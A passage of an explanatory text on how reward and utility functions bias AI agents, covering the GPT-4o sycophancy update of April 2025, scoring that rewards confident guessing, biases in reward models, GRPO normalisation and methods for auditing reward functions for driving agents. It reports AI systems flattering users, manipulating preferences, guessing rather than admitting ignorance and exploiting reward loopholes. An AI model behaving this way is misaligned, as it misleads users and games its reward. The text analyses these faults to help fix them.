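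The condition doesn't rule out all harmful influence. Suppose either task earns 2 points an hour, the owner will arrive in an hour, and the robot stops work three hours after that. If the robot waits for the owner, it works for three hours and earns 6 points. If it sets the switch now by tossing a coin, it works for four hours and earns 8. The coin keeps the average probability at 50%, so the condition holds, but half the time the robot spends all four hours on a task the owner didn't want. If unwanted work is worth nothing to the owner, the owner gets 4 points on average instead of 6.

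Influence can also be slow and unplanned. Milli and colleagues note that people tend to follow accounts that appear in their timelines, so Twitter's algorithm gradually shapes even the chronological timeline they compared it with. A recommender rewarded for engagement can increase its reward by finding what users like or by changing what they like, and engagement data alone don't show which it did.

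If preferences change, a designer also has to decide which ones count. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* gives the example of an enthusiastic meat-eater who may come to love salad and despise meat. A meal-planning agent that caused this change would have failed by her old preferences but succeeded by her new ones. Anyone who claims that the agent's specification is biased therefore has to say which point in time they are taking the person's preferences from.

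### Correcting for human error

One remedy is to model people's errors in more detail. Beshears and colleagues describe an approach with two parts: a model of behaviour that includes people's biases, and a set of rules about which of its parameters represent their interests. In the earlier investment example, a person plans to invest and then doesn't, whereas someone with consistent preferences would decide the same way both times. A researcher can use such reversals to estimate that she gives the future half weight. Data cannot settle whether this half weight is a mistake, and therefore whether an agent should help her invest. An advantage of the approach is that it makes this separate judgement explicit. However, it takes a lot of work, and its conclusions can be wrong if the model leaves out an important bias.

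Better data can reduce the need for a model. Beshears and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced people's choices and requiring people to choose without a default. When one firm required new employees to say yes or no to its savings plan, enrolment was higher than when they had to opt in and lower than when they were enrolled automatically, though slightly closer to the latter. For a driving agent, this would mean learning from how people drive after months with a car, and asking them to choose a driving style instead of recording that they kept the factory setting.

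Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, take the opposite approach and change how people answer to fit the algorithm's assumption. In one experiment, they taught people to compare segments of a simulated delivery van's path by calculating either partial return or regret. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training moved answers significantly towards the intended model. Regret training improved the learned rewards, but partial-return training made them worse, which the researchers attribute to the ambiguities described earlier.

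In a second experiment, people who had been trained on the van judged a spaceship with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret didn't measurably change people's answers. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the people trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already answered mostly according to regret.

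Changing the question is much easier. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group which path they preferred, a second which path had better immediate outcomes, and a third which path reflected better decision-making. With nine people in each group, the question about outcomes produced a small but significant shift towards partial return. The question about decisions had no significant effect on answers, although the rewards learned from those answers were somewhat better. In a version with random events, a question meant to move people towards a third model significantly moved them towards regret instead.

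These groups are small. Because all participants had learned the true rewards beforehand, the experiments can show that training changes how people express a known goal, but not that it leaves their own values unchanged. A change in values is the main worry if a company trains raters to judge what a chatbot should say. A rater who has learned to consider only immediate outcomes may stop reporting a concern that the designer never thought of.

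A third remedy is for the agent to remain uncertain about the utility function. Suppose again that the passenger brakes at half of all speed bumps. She may be indifferent, or her weight on speed may be 0.1 and she overlooks half the bumps, in which case braking is better by 1.00. A car that considers both explanations possible should brake, because braking is no worse under the first and better under the second.

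But a third explanation fits just as well. Her weight on speed may be 0.4, and she may brake half the time out of habit, in which case accelerating is better by 1.55. If the car assigns all three explanations equal probability, accelerating is better by about 0.18 on average. If it assigns habit half the probability of each of the others, braking is better by 0.09. More observations of the same kind won't change the probabilities the designer set, because all three explanations predict that she will brake at half the bumps. Uncertainty is most useful when the car can get a different kind of evidence, for example by pointing out the next bump before she reaches it and observing what she does.

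## How do reward choices bias language models?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After training the model to predict text from a large corpus, developers use reinforcement learning to make its answers more useful. Each answer is an episode, and the model usually receives a single reward at the end.

Most of these rewards come from reward models, automatic checkers or written rubrics. A reward model learns from the choices of raters, who follow the developers' guidelines. Christian, Kirk and colleagues point out in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) that a reward model's single score often merges aims such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

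An automatic checker compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs the model's code. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical rule for maths, which gives a reward of 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Flattery cannot raise this reward, but the method works only where someone can verify the answer. The reward also doesn't depend on anything else in the response, including whether the reasoning is sound.

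A rubric is a utility function written in words. It lists criteria, which serve as objectives, and assigns them points, which serve as weights. Another language model usually does the grading, which introduces further errors.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines many reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with the Model Spec, its published rules for its models' behaviour. OpenAI says that the set of signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves after training.

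On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

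OpenAI did not identify the primary signal or give any weights, but a hypothetical example shows how such a shift can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings have a weight of w and the primary signal has a weight of 1 − w, the candid answer's combined score is higher by 0.2 − 0.6w. When w exceeds one third, the flattering answer scores higher, even though the primary signal's scores have not changed.

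The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI ran before deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update based on that response and later called this the wrong decision.

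The A/B test was a weak check on this change because its metrics included thumbs ratings. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should score well on that metric whether or not its answers have improved.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch.

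OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This diagnosis concerns the time horizon instead of the balance among signals, so it calls for a different repair. A longer horizon helps only if people tire of flattery; otherwise, long-term satisfaction would reward it too. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the thumbs reward to see whether the sycophancy went away, so how much that reward contributed is still a guess, though a plausible one. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the result was an error by OpenAI's own standard.

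### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Some of these errors arise before any reward is used. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages it.

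If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. A model therefore scores better on average by guessing whenever the guess could be right, even if it is picking a random date for someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 out of 1,000 questions. One says "I don't know" to the other 400 and scores 600. The other guesses and gets 40 of them right, so it scores 640 but makes 360 false statements.

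Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence the designer wants the model to have before it answers. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3 and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but by its own formula that penalty sets the threshold at two thirds.)

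| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 3, the honest model in the example still scores 600 and the guesser falls to −440.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers simply right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10 with a rubric, but "I don't know" may still score below a "fair" answer that contains a made-up claim. A rubric can easily have this flaw. For example, one for medical questions might give 4 points for naming the right condition, 3 for the right treatment, 2 for advising when to see a doctor and 1 for admitting uncertainty. An answer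 that admits uncertainty and says when to see a doctor earns 3. A confident guess that is right one time in five, with the same advice about seeing a doctor, earns 0.2 × 7 + 2 = 3.4 on average. Deducting one point for naming the wrong condition would lower the guess's average to 2.6.

The paper mainly discusses benchmarks, which developers try to do well on, but a checker that scores answers as 1 or 0 creates the same incentive directly in training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which may score confident and fluent answers higher than accurate ones.

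Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a cautious model does better than a bold one only when the penalty is severe. If the threshold is stated, a single model can do best under every penalty by answering whenever its confidence meets the threshold.

Researchers have since trained models with scores of this kind. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) added a reward for saying "I don't know" to training in which automatic checkers grade the answers. Across several models and datasets, moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced the number of wrong answers without severely hurting performance, and larger models benefited most. Such a reward can have the same effect as a penalty for wrong answers. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, a score of 0.75 for abstaining makes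 answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids choosing one threshold. The model gives an answer and states its confidence c, and the reward averages the score over many thresholds. One version works out as

reward = v − (c − v)²,

where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The model earns 0.36 on average if it states 60% confidence but only 0.20 if it claims to be certain, so the best policy is to be honest. Whoever uses the model can then ignore answers below any threshold they like.

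These rewards have limits, several of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A date off by a day counts the same as one off by a century, and a biography with one false sentence counts the same as one with ten. A model can also express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question, none of which fits the scheme. The ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, which differs between users. Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical and accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as everyone can see them. An arbitrary threshold is reasonable for an exam, but in training it determines how often the finished chatbot misleads people and how often it refuses to help them.

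A severe penalty can also stop a weak model from learning. If a model is right 30% of the time and cannot tell which answers are right, a penalty of 3 makes each answer worth −1.8 on average. Its best policy is then to say "I don't know" to everything, and a model that never answers gets no reward that could teach it to answer better. This may be one reason moderate rewards for abstaining worked well.

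The wider claim that scoring explains why models still invent facts rests on an argument about incentives. Search tools and better reasoning also reduce invented facts, but the incentive to guess remains when they don't find an answer.

### What reward models favour

Many chatbot answers can't be automatically verified, so developers need reward models to score them, and these models have unintended biases. The best known is a preference for longer answers, which Christian and colleagues note has persisted despite attempts to balance the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that the relationship between length and reward levels off beyond about 100 tokens in an uncorrected reward model. Some of the preference is therefore legitimate, since the first few sentences of an answer usually add more information than later ones.

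Reward models also favour confident answers. In experiments that the same paper summarises, they gave a higher score to an otherwise identical answer when it ended with a higher confidence rating, and they could score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. A developer who uses one reward to train a model to say "I don't know" may therefore be using another that trains it to sound certain.

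A bias toward agreeing with the user is harder to measure, because agreeing is often right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used questions in which the user states a misconception. For each question, it sampled 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for a substantial share of the questions, and the patterns were similar across datasets and types of reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models* (2025) also found standard reward models vulnerable to flattering but wrong answers, especially when much of the training data was contaminated with that bias.

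Reward models differ a good deal, however. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) includes a quick test, which its developers ran on two popular models. One penalised confident wording and heavy formatting, while the other rewarded both. Both strongly penalised sycophancy. The test used only two pairs of answers for each trait, so it is much weaker evidence on sycophancy than 128 answers per question, but it gives reason not to assume that every reward model has the same biases.

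Correcting one bias in a reward model can create another. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models whose developers had tried to remove a preference for length, and found signs that they had overcorrected. The paper's remedy changed scores by less than 10% for short answers and, in one model, by up to 20% for long ones. Biases can also be linked, as in a 2026 experiment cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, where training a policy to exploit either length or sycophancy also made it worse on the other.

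#### One-word answers

Christian and colleagues looked for preferences that nobody had thought to test. They took ten open-source reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all ranked highly on a public leaderboard, and used each to score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

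Two reward models from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama, scored words quite differently. The Gemma model gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", and the Llama model to "freedom", "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma model's lowest-scoring tokens included slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's were mostly fragments of code. But the Llama model also gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary, and "blacks" was among the Gemma model's lowest-scoring tokens.

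Christian and colleagues compared reward models with people using data from a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation between a reward model and the visitors was 0.29, which means they ordered about 65 of every 100 pairs the same way. Between two reward models, the average was 0.55, or about 78 pairs in 100. Out of about 7,500 items, the visitors ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, and the reward models ranked it 320th on average.

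The visitors do not represent the public, and they saw pictures that the reward models did not. A group's name could also score low as "the greatest thing ever" only because it is an odd answer. That explanation is less convincing for the token "Jews", which appeared in the lowest-scoring short phrases for both the greatest thing ever and the worst. If a word lowers the score for both questions, the model is probably penalising the mention itself. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear too often in the harmful answers that raters reject, so that training against hateful text also teaches the reward model to penalise references to the people that such text targets. They tested single words and short phrases, so the effect on a finished chatbot's ordinary answers is unknown.

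Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word is, the effect was still significant in eight of the ten models for "the worst thing ever", in five for "greatest" and in two for "best". Raters' judgements of quality don't obviously explain this. A more likely source is the pretrained language model that each reward model starts from, which learned to predict common words.

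*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in reward models' values to the pretrained models they were built on. Reward models built on Llama favoured words about agency, such as individual freedom and achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion (connection with other people). The same difference appeared in the chat versions of Llama and Gemma and in the original pretrained models, before anyone had collected a rating. A developer's choice of starting model, even if based on size or price, therefore partly determines the values that the reward will express.

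### How combining rewards changes their weights

Developers often train on several rewards at once, and the training algorithm can change how much each one counts. Many use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with one another. Each answer's advantage is

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

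Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also divides each answer's effect by its length, so that long answers don't dominate.

Liu, Chen and colleagues showed that both divisions have side effects. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, dividing by length gives each token a push of −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, while among right answers it favours short ones. The reward doesn't cause this bias, since it is 1 or 0 at any length.

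Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards for each question's answers gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. With sixteen answers per question, the division roughly doubles the weight of a question that the model gets right once relative to one that it gets right eight times.

Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, leaves out both divisions. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it kept wrong answers much shorter and did about as well on maths benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, which many people took as a sign of emerging reasoning ability. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that some of this growth may come from the formula. They also checked five open-source versions of PPO, an older algorithm, and found the same division by length in all of them, although PPO's published definition does not include it.

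Other researchers have confirmed parts of this. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that models trained on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than models trained only on right ones, as expected if wrong answers cause the growth. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones under GRPO, though hard questions could also produce that pattern.

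It is still unclear why answers grow longer. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes a trillion-parameter model, reports that answers kept getting longer even on simple questions that the model already answered perfectly. It attributes this to a formula that weights every token equally and so gives longer answers more credit. But according to Liu, Chen and colleagues' derivation, the plain objective requires roughly this equal weighting. Either the derivation misses something that matters in practice or another part of Ring-Zero's training lengthens the answers.

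Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards can also weaken a penalty for guessing. For example, a designer who wants the model to guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right might give a reward of 1 for a right guess, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If one of four answers to a question is a guess and the other three are "I don't know", the guess has an advantage of 1.5 if it is right and −1.5 if it is wrong, so training favours guessing whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. With two guesses among the four answers, the threshold is about 58%. Without the division, the advantages in the one-guess case are 0.75 and −2.25, and the threshold is 75% as intended.

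#### Adding up different rewards

Designers who use several rewards usually add them up and then apply GRPO to the total. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that a reward that varies a lot between answers can dominate the total, whatever weights the designer intended.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also point out in *GDPO* that normalising the total of several rewards can hide differences between answers. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two answers per question. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, so an answer that meets both goals gets no more encouragement than one that meets a single goal. GDPO normalises each reward separately and adds the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions.

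Normalising each reward separately also changes how much the rewards count relative to one another. In one of the experiments, a model learning to call external tools received a reward between −3 and 3 for the correctness of each call and a reward of 0 or 1 for its format.

| Answer | Correctness | Format | Total | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
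| P | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | −0.48 |
| R | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.24 | 0.48 |
| S | −3 | 1 | −2 | −1.20 | −0.30 |

Adding the rewards before normalising them makes one point for format count as much as one point for correctness, and the fully correct answer P ranks first. Normalising them before adding makes a point for format count about 4.5 times as much as a point for correctness, and R ranks first although its tool call is mostly wrong. The designer's weights are equal in both cases. The ratio also varies from question to question because it depends on how much the answers in each group differ.

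The separate method did better in Liu, Dong and colleagues' tests. Averaged over five runs with a small model, it made correct tool calls 32.8% of the time, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and used the right format 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.3%. When they removed the standard deviation from GRPO, as Dr. GRPO does, the model made correct tool calls 29.3% of the time but never used the right format, which they attribute to unstable training. The relative scale of the two rewards cannot explain this failure, because it is the same in both versions of GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation distorts the weighting of questions but may also help a model learn a second reward, so neither version is clearly the right default.

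#### Weights that hardly matter

Liu, Dong and colleagues also tested whether changing reward weights has the effect designers expect. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on maths problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer and up to 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 and then 0.5 should have led to more long answers. But on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, the share of answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It increased clearly only when the weight was 0.25.

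They explain that the model concentrates on whichever reward is easier to earn. Simple arithmetic may account for part of the result. Suppose a long answer is right 60% of the time and a short one 40%. If the length reward has weight w and only the short answer earns it, the short answer scores 0.4 + w on average and the long one 0.6, so the short answer is better for any w above 0.2. Weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 therefore all have the same best policy.

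The remedy that worked was to give the point for length only when the answer is correct. The short answer in the example then scores 0.4 × (1 + w), which is higher than the long answer's 0.6 only if w is above 0.5. On a harder problem, where a long answer is right 30% of the time and a short one 10%, w would have to exceed 2.

| Training on AIME problems | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
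|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate normalisation, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Separate normalisation, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Training with the unconditional reward lowered the model's accuracy on these problems under both methods. Changing the weight on length also had a steadier effect with the conditional reward.

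The conditional reward replaces the weighted sum of correctness and brevity, but it also reflects a judgement that the length of a wrong answer doesn't matter. A wrong answer scores 0 whether it runs to 200 tokens or 30,000, although the longer one takes more compute to produce and takes the user longer to read before finding out that it is wrong.

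## How can a reward or utility function be tested for bias?

The usual way to test a reward function is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this can make a good reward function look bad if the training algorithm fails to optimise it, or a bad one look good if its faults happen not to affect the best policy in the test environment. For example, suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the reward function ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A is closed after deployment, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

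Testers can find many biases by examining the reward function itself, sometimes using only arithmetic. But every test needs a reference standard, and it cannot detect a bias that the standard shares.

### Eight checks on paper

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions in autonomous driving and applied them to 19 publications. They examined ten of the publications closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. A reward function that fails any of the first five checks has a fault, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

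| Check | What the tester looks for | Reference standard | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no proof that they are harmless | A list of the outcomes that matter | Wrong weights on those outcomes |
| Preference order | Two episodes that the reward function ranks the wrong way round | Agreement among people | Trade-offs on which people disagree |
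| Risk tolerance | The accident rate at which not acting becomes better | An acceptable accident rate | Harms other than accidents |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that increases the return | The tester's judgement | Loopholes no agent has found yet |
| Missing objectives | Outcomes that the reward function ignores | A complete list of outcomes | Outcomes nobody listed |
| Redundant objectives | Two terms that measure the same outcome | The intended weight of each outcome | Overlap that shows up only in use |
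| Trial and error | Changes made only to improve training | A record of the design process | Mistakes in the first draft |
| Incomplete description | A missing discount factor, time step or rule for ending episodes | A full written specification | Errors that the description includes |

Thirteen of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed clearly used shaping rewards, and two more arguably did. Some penalised the car for leaving the centre of its lane, changing lanes or having its turn signal on. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Of the ten publications they examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward or argued that it was safe. One acknowledged that its racing car took poor lines partly because the reward kept it near the middle of the track.

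For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine ranked the crash higher.

One of the seven reward functions comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the car earns 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of speed it gains. It loses up to 2 points for leaving its lane and up to 0.00002 for collision damage, which is as much as it would earn for driving 0.02 millimetres. On a one-kilometre route, a car that drives 500 metres, reaches 60 kilometres per hour, leaves its lane and crashes scores about 501 points (500 + 3 − 2), while a parked car scores 0.

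These calculations ignore discounting, although nearly all the papers used it, and they assume a speed or route length where a paper gave none. Neither choice matters much here. The car earns points all the way to the crash, and discounting would make the penalty at the end even smaller.

The preference check can also find subtler faults. If a car is rewarded for the share of the route it completes, a taxi service that always drops its passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second service for their own commutes, but the reward doesn't reflect that preference.

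### How much risk does a reward function accept?

A reward function can pass the preference check by ranking a parked car above one that is sure to crash, yet still favour driving that causes far too many crashes. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre, loses 100 points per collision and scores 0 if it stays parked. With one collision every 100 kilometres, it gains 100 points and loses 100, so driving scores the same as staying parked. With slightly fewer collisions, driving scores better.

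To find this indifference point for any reward function, the tester chooses a safe option and a gamble with a good and a bad outcome. If G is the return and p the probability of the good outcome, the tester solves

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Suppose every trip is 10 kilometres long and any crash happens halfway. A successful trip scores 10 and a crash scores 5 − 100 = −95, so p is 95/105, or about 0.905. That is 9.5 successful trips for every crash. The successful trips cover 95 kilometres and the crashed trip adds 5, which again makes 100.

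Knox and colleagues solved this equation for the two reward functions that passed the preference check, one for crossing an intersection and one for driving through a crowd, which came from a system called LeTS-Drive.

| Reward function | Success | Parked | Crash | p | Kilometres per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.835 | 0.11 |
| Crowd | −31.4 | −120 | −2,342 | 0.962 | 1.02 |

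(For the crash in the crowd, the paper prints a return of −515.71, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, which is also the value that leads to the printed p.)

The intersection reward therefore ranks a car that crashes on one crossing in six above one that stays put. Even the more cautious crowd reward allows about 2,000 times as many collisions per kilometre as Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. They estimate that these drivers travel roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision. The estimate assumes that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, which implies about 75,000 kilometres per collision for that age group as a whole, the group with the most collisions.

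The comparison is rough because the human figures include only collisions reported to the police, and the intersection route is 20 metres long and covers only the most dangerous part of a drive. But a crash on every sixth crossing is still unacceptable. Raising the intersection reward's threshold to even the drunk teenager's 2,000 kilometres per collision would require a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

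Such a penalty could teach an inexperienced agent to stay parked, since any attempt to drive would probably end in a crash. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The size of penalty that helps an agent learn depends on how well it drives, but the true reward shouldn't change with the agent's skill.

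The designer also needs to choose an acceptable accident rate, which is contested. One option is to express everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, a figure for weighing small reductions in the risk of death, at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth one dollar and deaths were the only cost, the indifference point would be one death per 11.6 million kilometres. People can debate whether that rate is safe enough more easily than they can debate a penalty of 10.

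In the remaining checks, Knox and colleagues judged that all ten reward functions left out at least one outcome that matters, and found that only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. The survey covers research published from 2017 to 2020, so it is not evidence about the rewards car companies use today.

### Scoring agreement with a stakeholder

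Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the preference check into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a record of what happened in one episode. A stakeholder, such as a doctor or traffic planner, ranks a set of trajectories from best to worst. The reward function and discount factor give a second ranking, by return. The coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

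coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, Q is the number in opposite orders, X is the number tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the stakeholder's ranking. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1.

The stakeholder can also rank gambles. In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but a stakeholder would probably rank it below. The two rankings match on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

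This score does not measure how much a disagreement matters. If the parked car had a return of 11 instead, the reward function would match the stakeholder's preference about the gamble but rank parking above a successful drive. The best policy would then be never to leave, but the coefficient would still be 0.67.

A reward function can also be faulty even when its coefficient is perfect. If a crash scores −100 and a parked car scores 0, the gamble averages −1 and the coefficient rises to 1. But the reward function would still score driving with a crash on one trip in twelve higher than staying parked, and none of the stakeholder's rankings would reveal this.

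The trajectories should therefore be varied. Muslimani and colleagues took theirs from partly trained agents with low, medium and high scores in Hungry Thirsty, the small simulated world in which many experts had earlier failed to write a sound reward. To see how many trajectories are enough, they ranked 54 reward functions by the coefficient, using small sets of trajectories and a set of 1,200. Rankings from 12 trajectories agreed with the ranking from 1,200 on about 91% of pairs on average, and rankings from 25 agreed on about 96%. A more complicated task would probably need more trajectories.

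Trajectories being compared should also start in the same state, because potential-based shaping can reverse the ranking of two trajectories that start in different states.

#### The user study

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. The participants had video clips of 12 trajectories and a ranking of them, supposedly from an expert. In some rounds they saw only the two reward functions, in others they also saw the coefficients, and in a third set they saw both the coefficients and a chart of where the rankings differed. A choice was right if agents trained on the chosen function did better than agents trained on the other.

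Participants chose correctly 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it and 95% with the chart as well. They also reported less mental effort, about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 7 compared with 3.2. They took 40% to 50% less time on average, but the difference was not statistically significant and excludes the time a real expert would need to rank the trajectories.

The study is weaker evidence than it appears from these numbers. The task's own measure of success, the number of steps without hunger, was used both to produce the "expert" ranking and to decide which choices were right. Participants could therefore see from the coefficient how well each reward function matched the standard used to mark their choices. The pairs were also very unequal. In 11 of the 12, agents trained on the worse function averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, while those trained on the better one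 averaged about 30 or more. The study shows that people will use a good score to avoid a very bad reward function, but it does not test whether a doctor's ranking would be good enough to produce such a score.

When a real stakeholder provides the ranking, that person's mistakes and interests affect the coefficient. For example, a reward that neglects South could have a coefficient of 1 if the manager of North's account did the ranking.

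### Measuring the distance between reward functions

If a trusted reward function already exists, as it does in a benchmark, a designer can compare a new one with it directly. But subtracting one from the other is misleading. Doubling every reward makes a large numerical difference but doesn't change how the function ranks policies. A reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its own negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

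Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) to avoid this. It first removes shaping. For a move from state s to s′ by action a, it replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where γ is the discount factor and E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. A potential that adds to the reward for reaching s′ takes the same amount, before discounting, from every reward for leaving it. Adding the discounted average reward for leaving s′ therefore cancels its effect.

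Suppose a van moves between a depot and a client, the discount factor is 0.5, and the van receives a reward of 1 for driving to the client. One engineer adds a shaping reward with a potential of 1 at the client and 0 at the depot. Another engineer rewards the van for the return trip instead.

| Move | Plain reward | With shaping | Both, shaping removed | Return-trip reward | Return-trip reward, shaping removed |
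|---|---|---|---|---|---|
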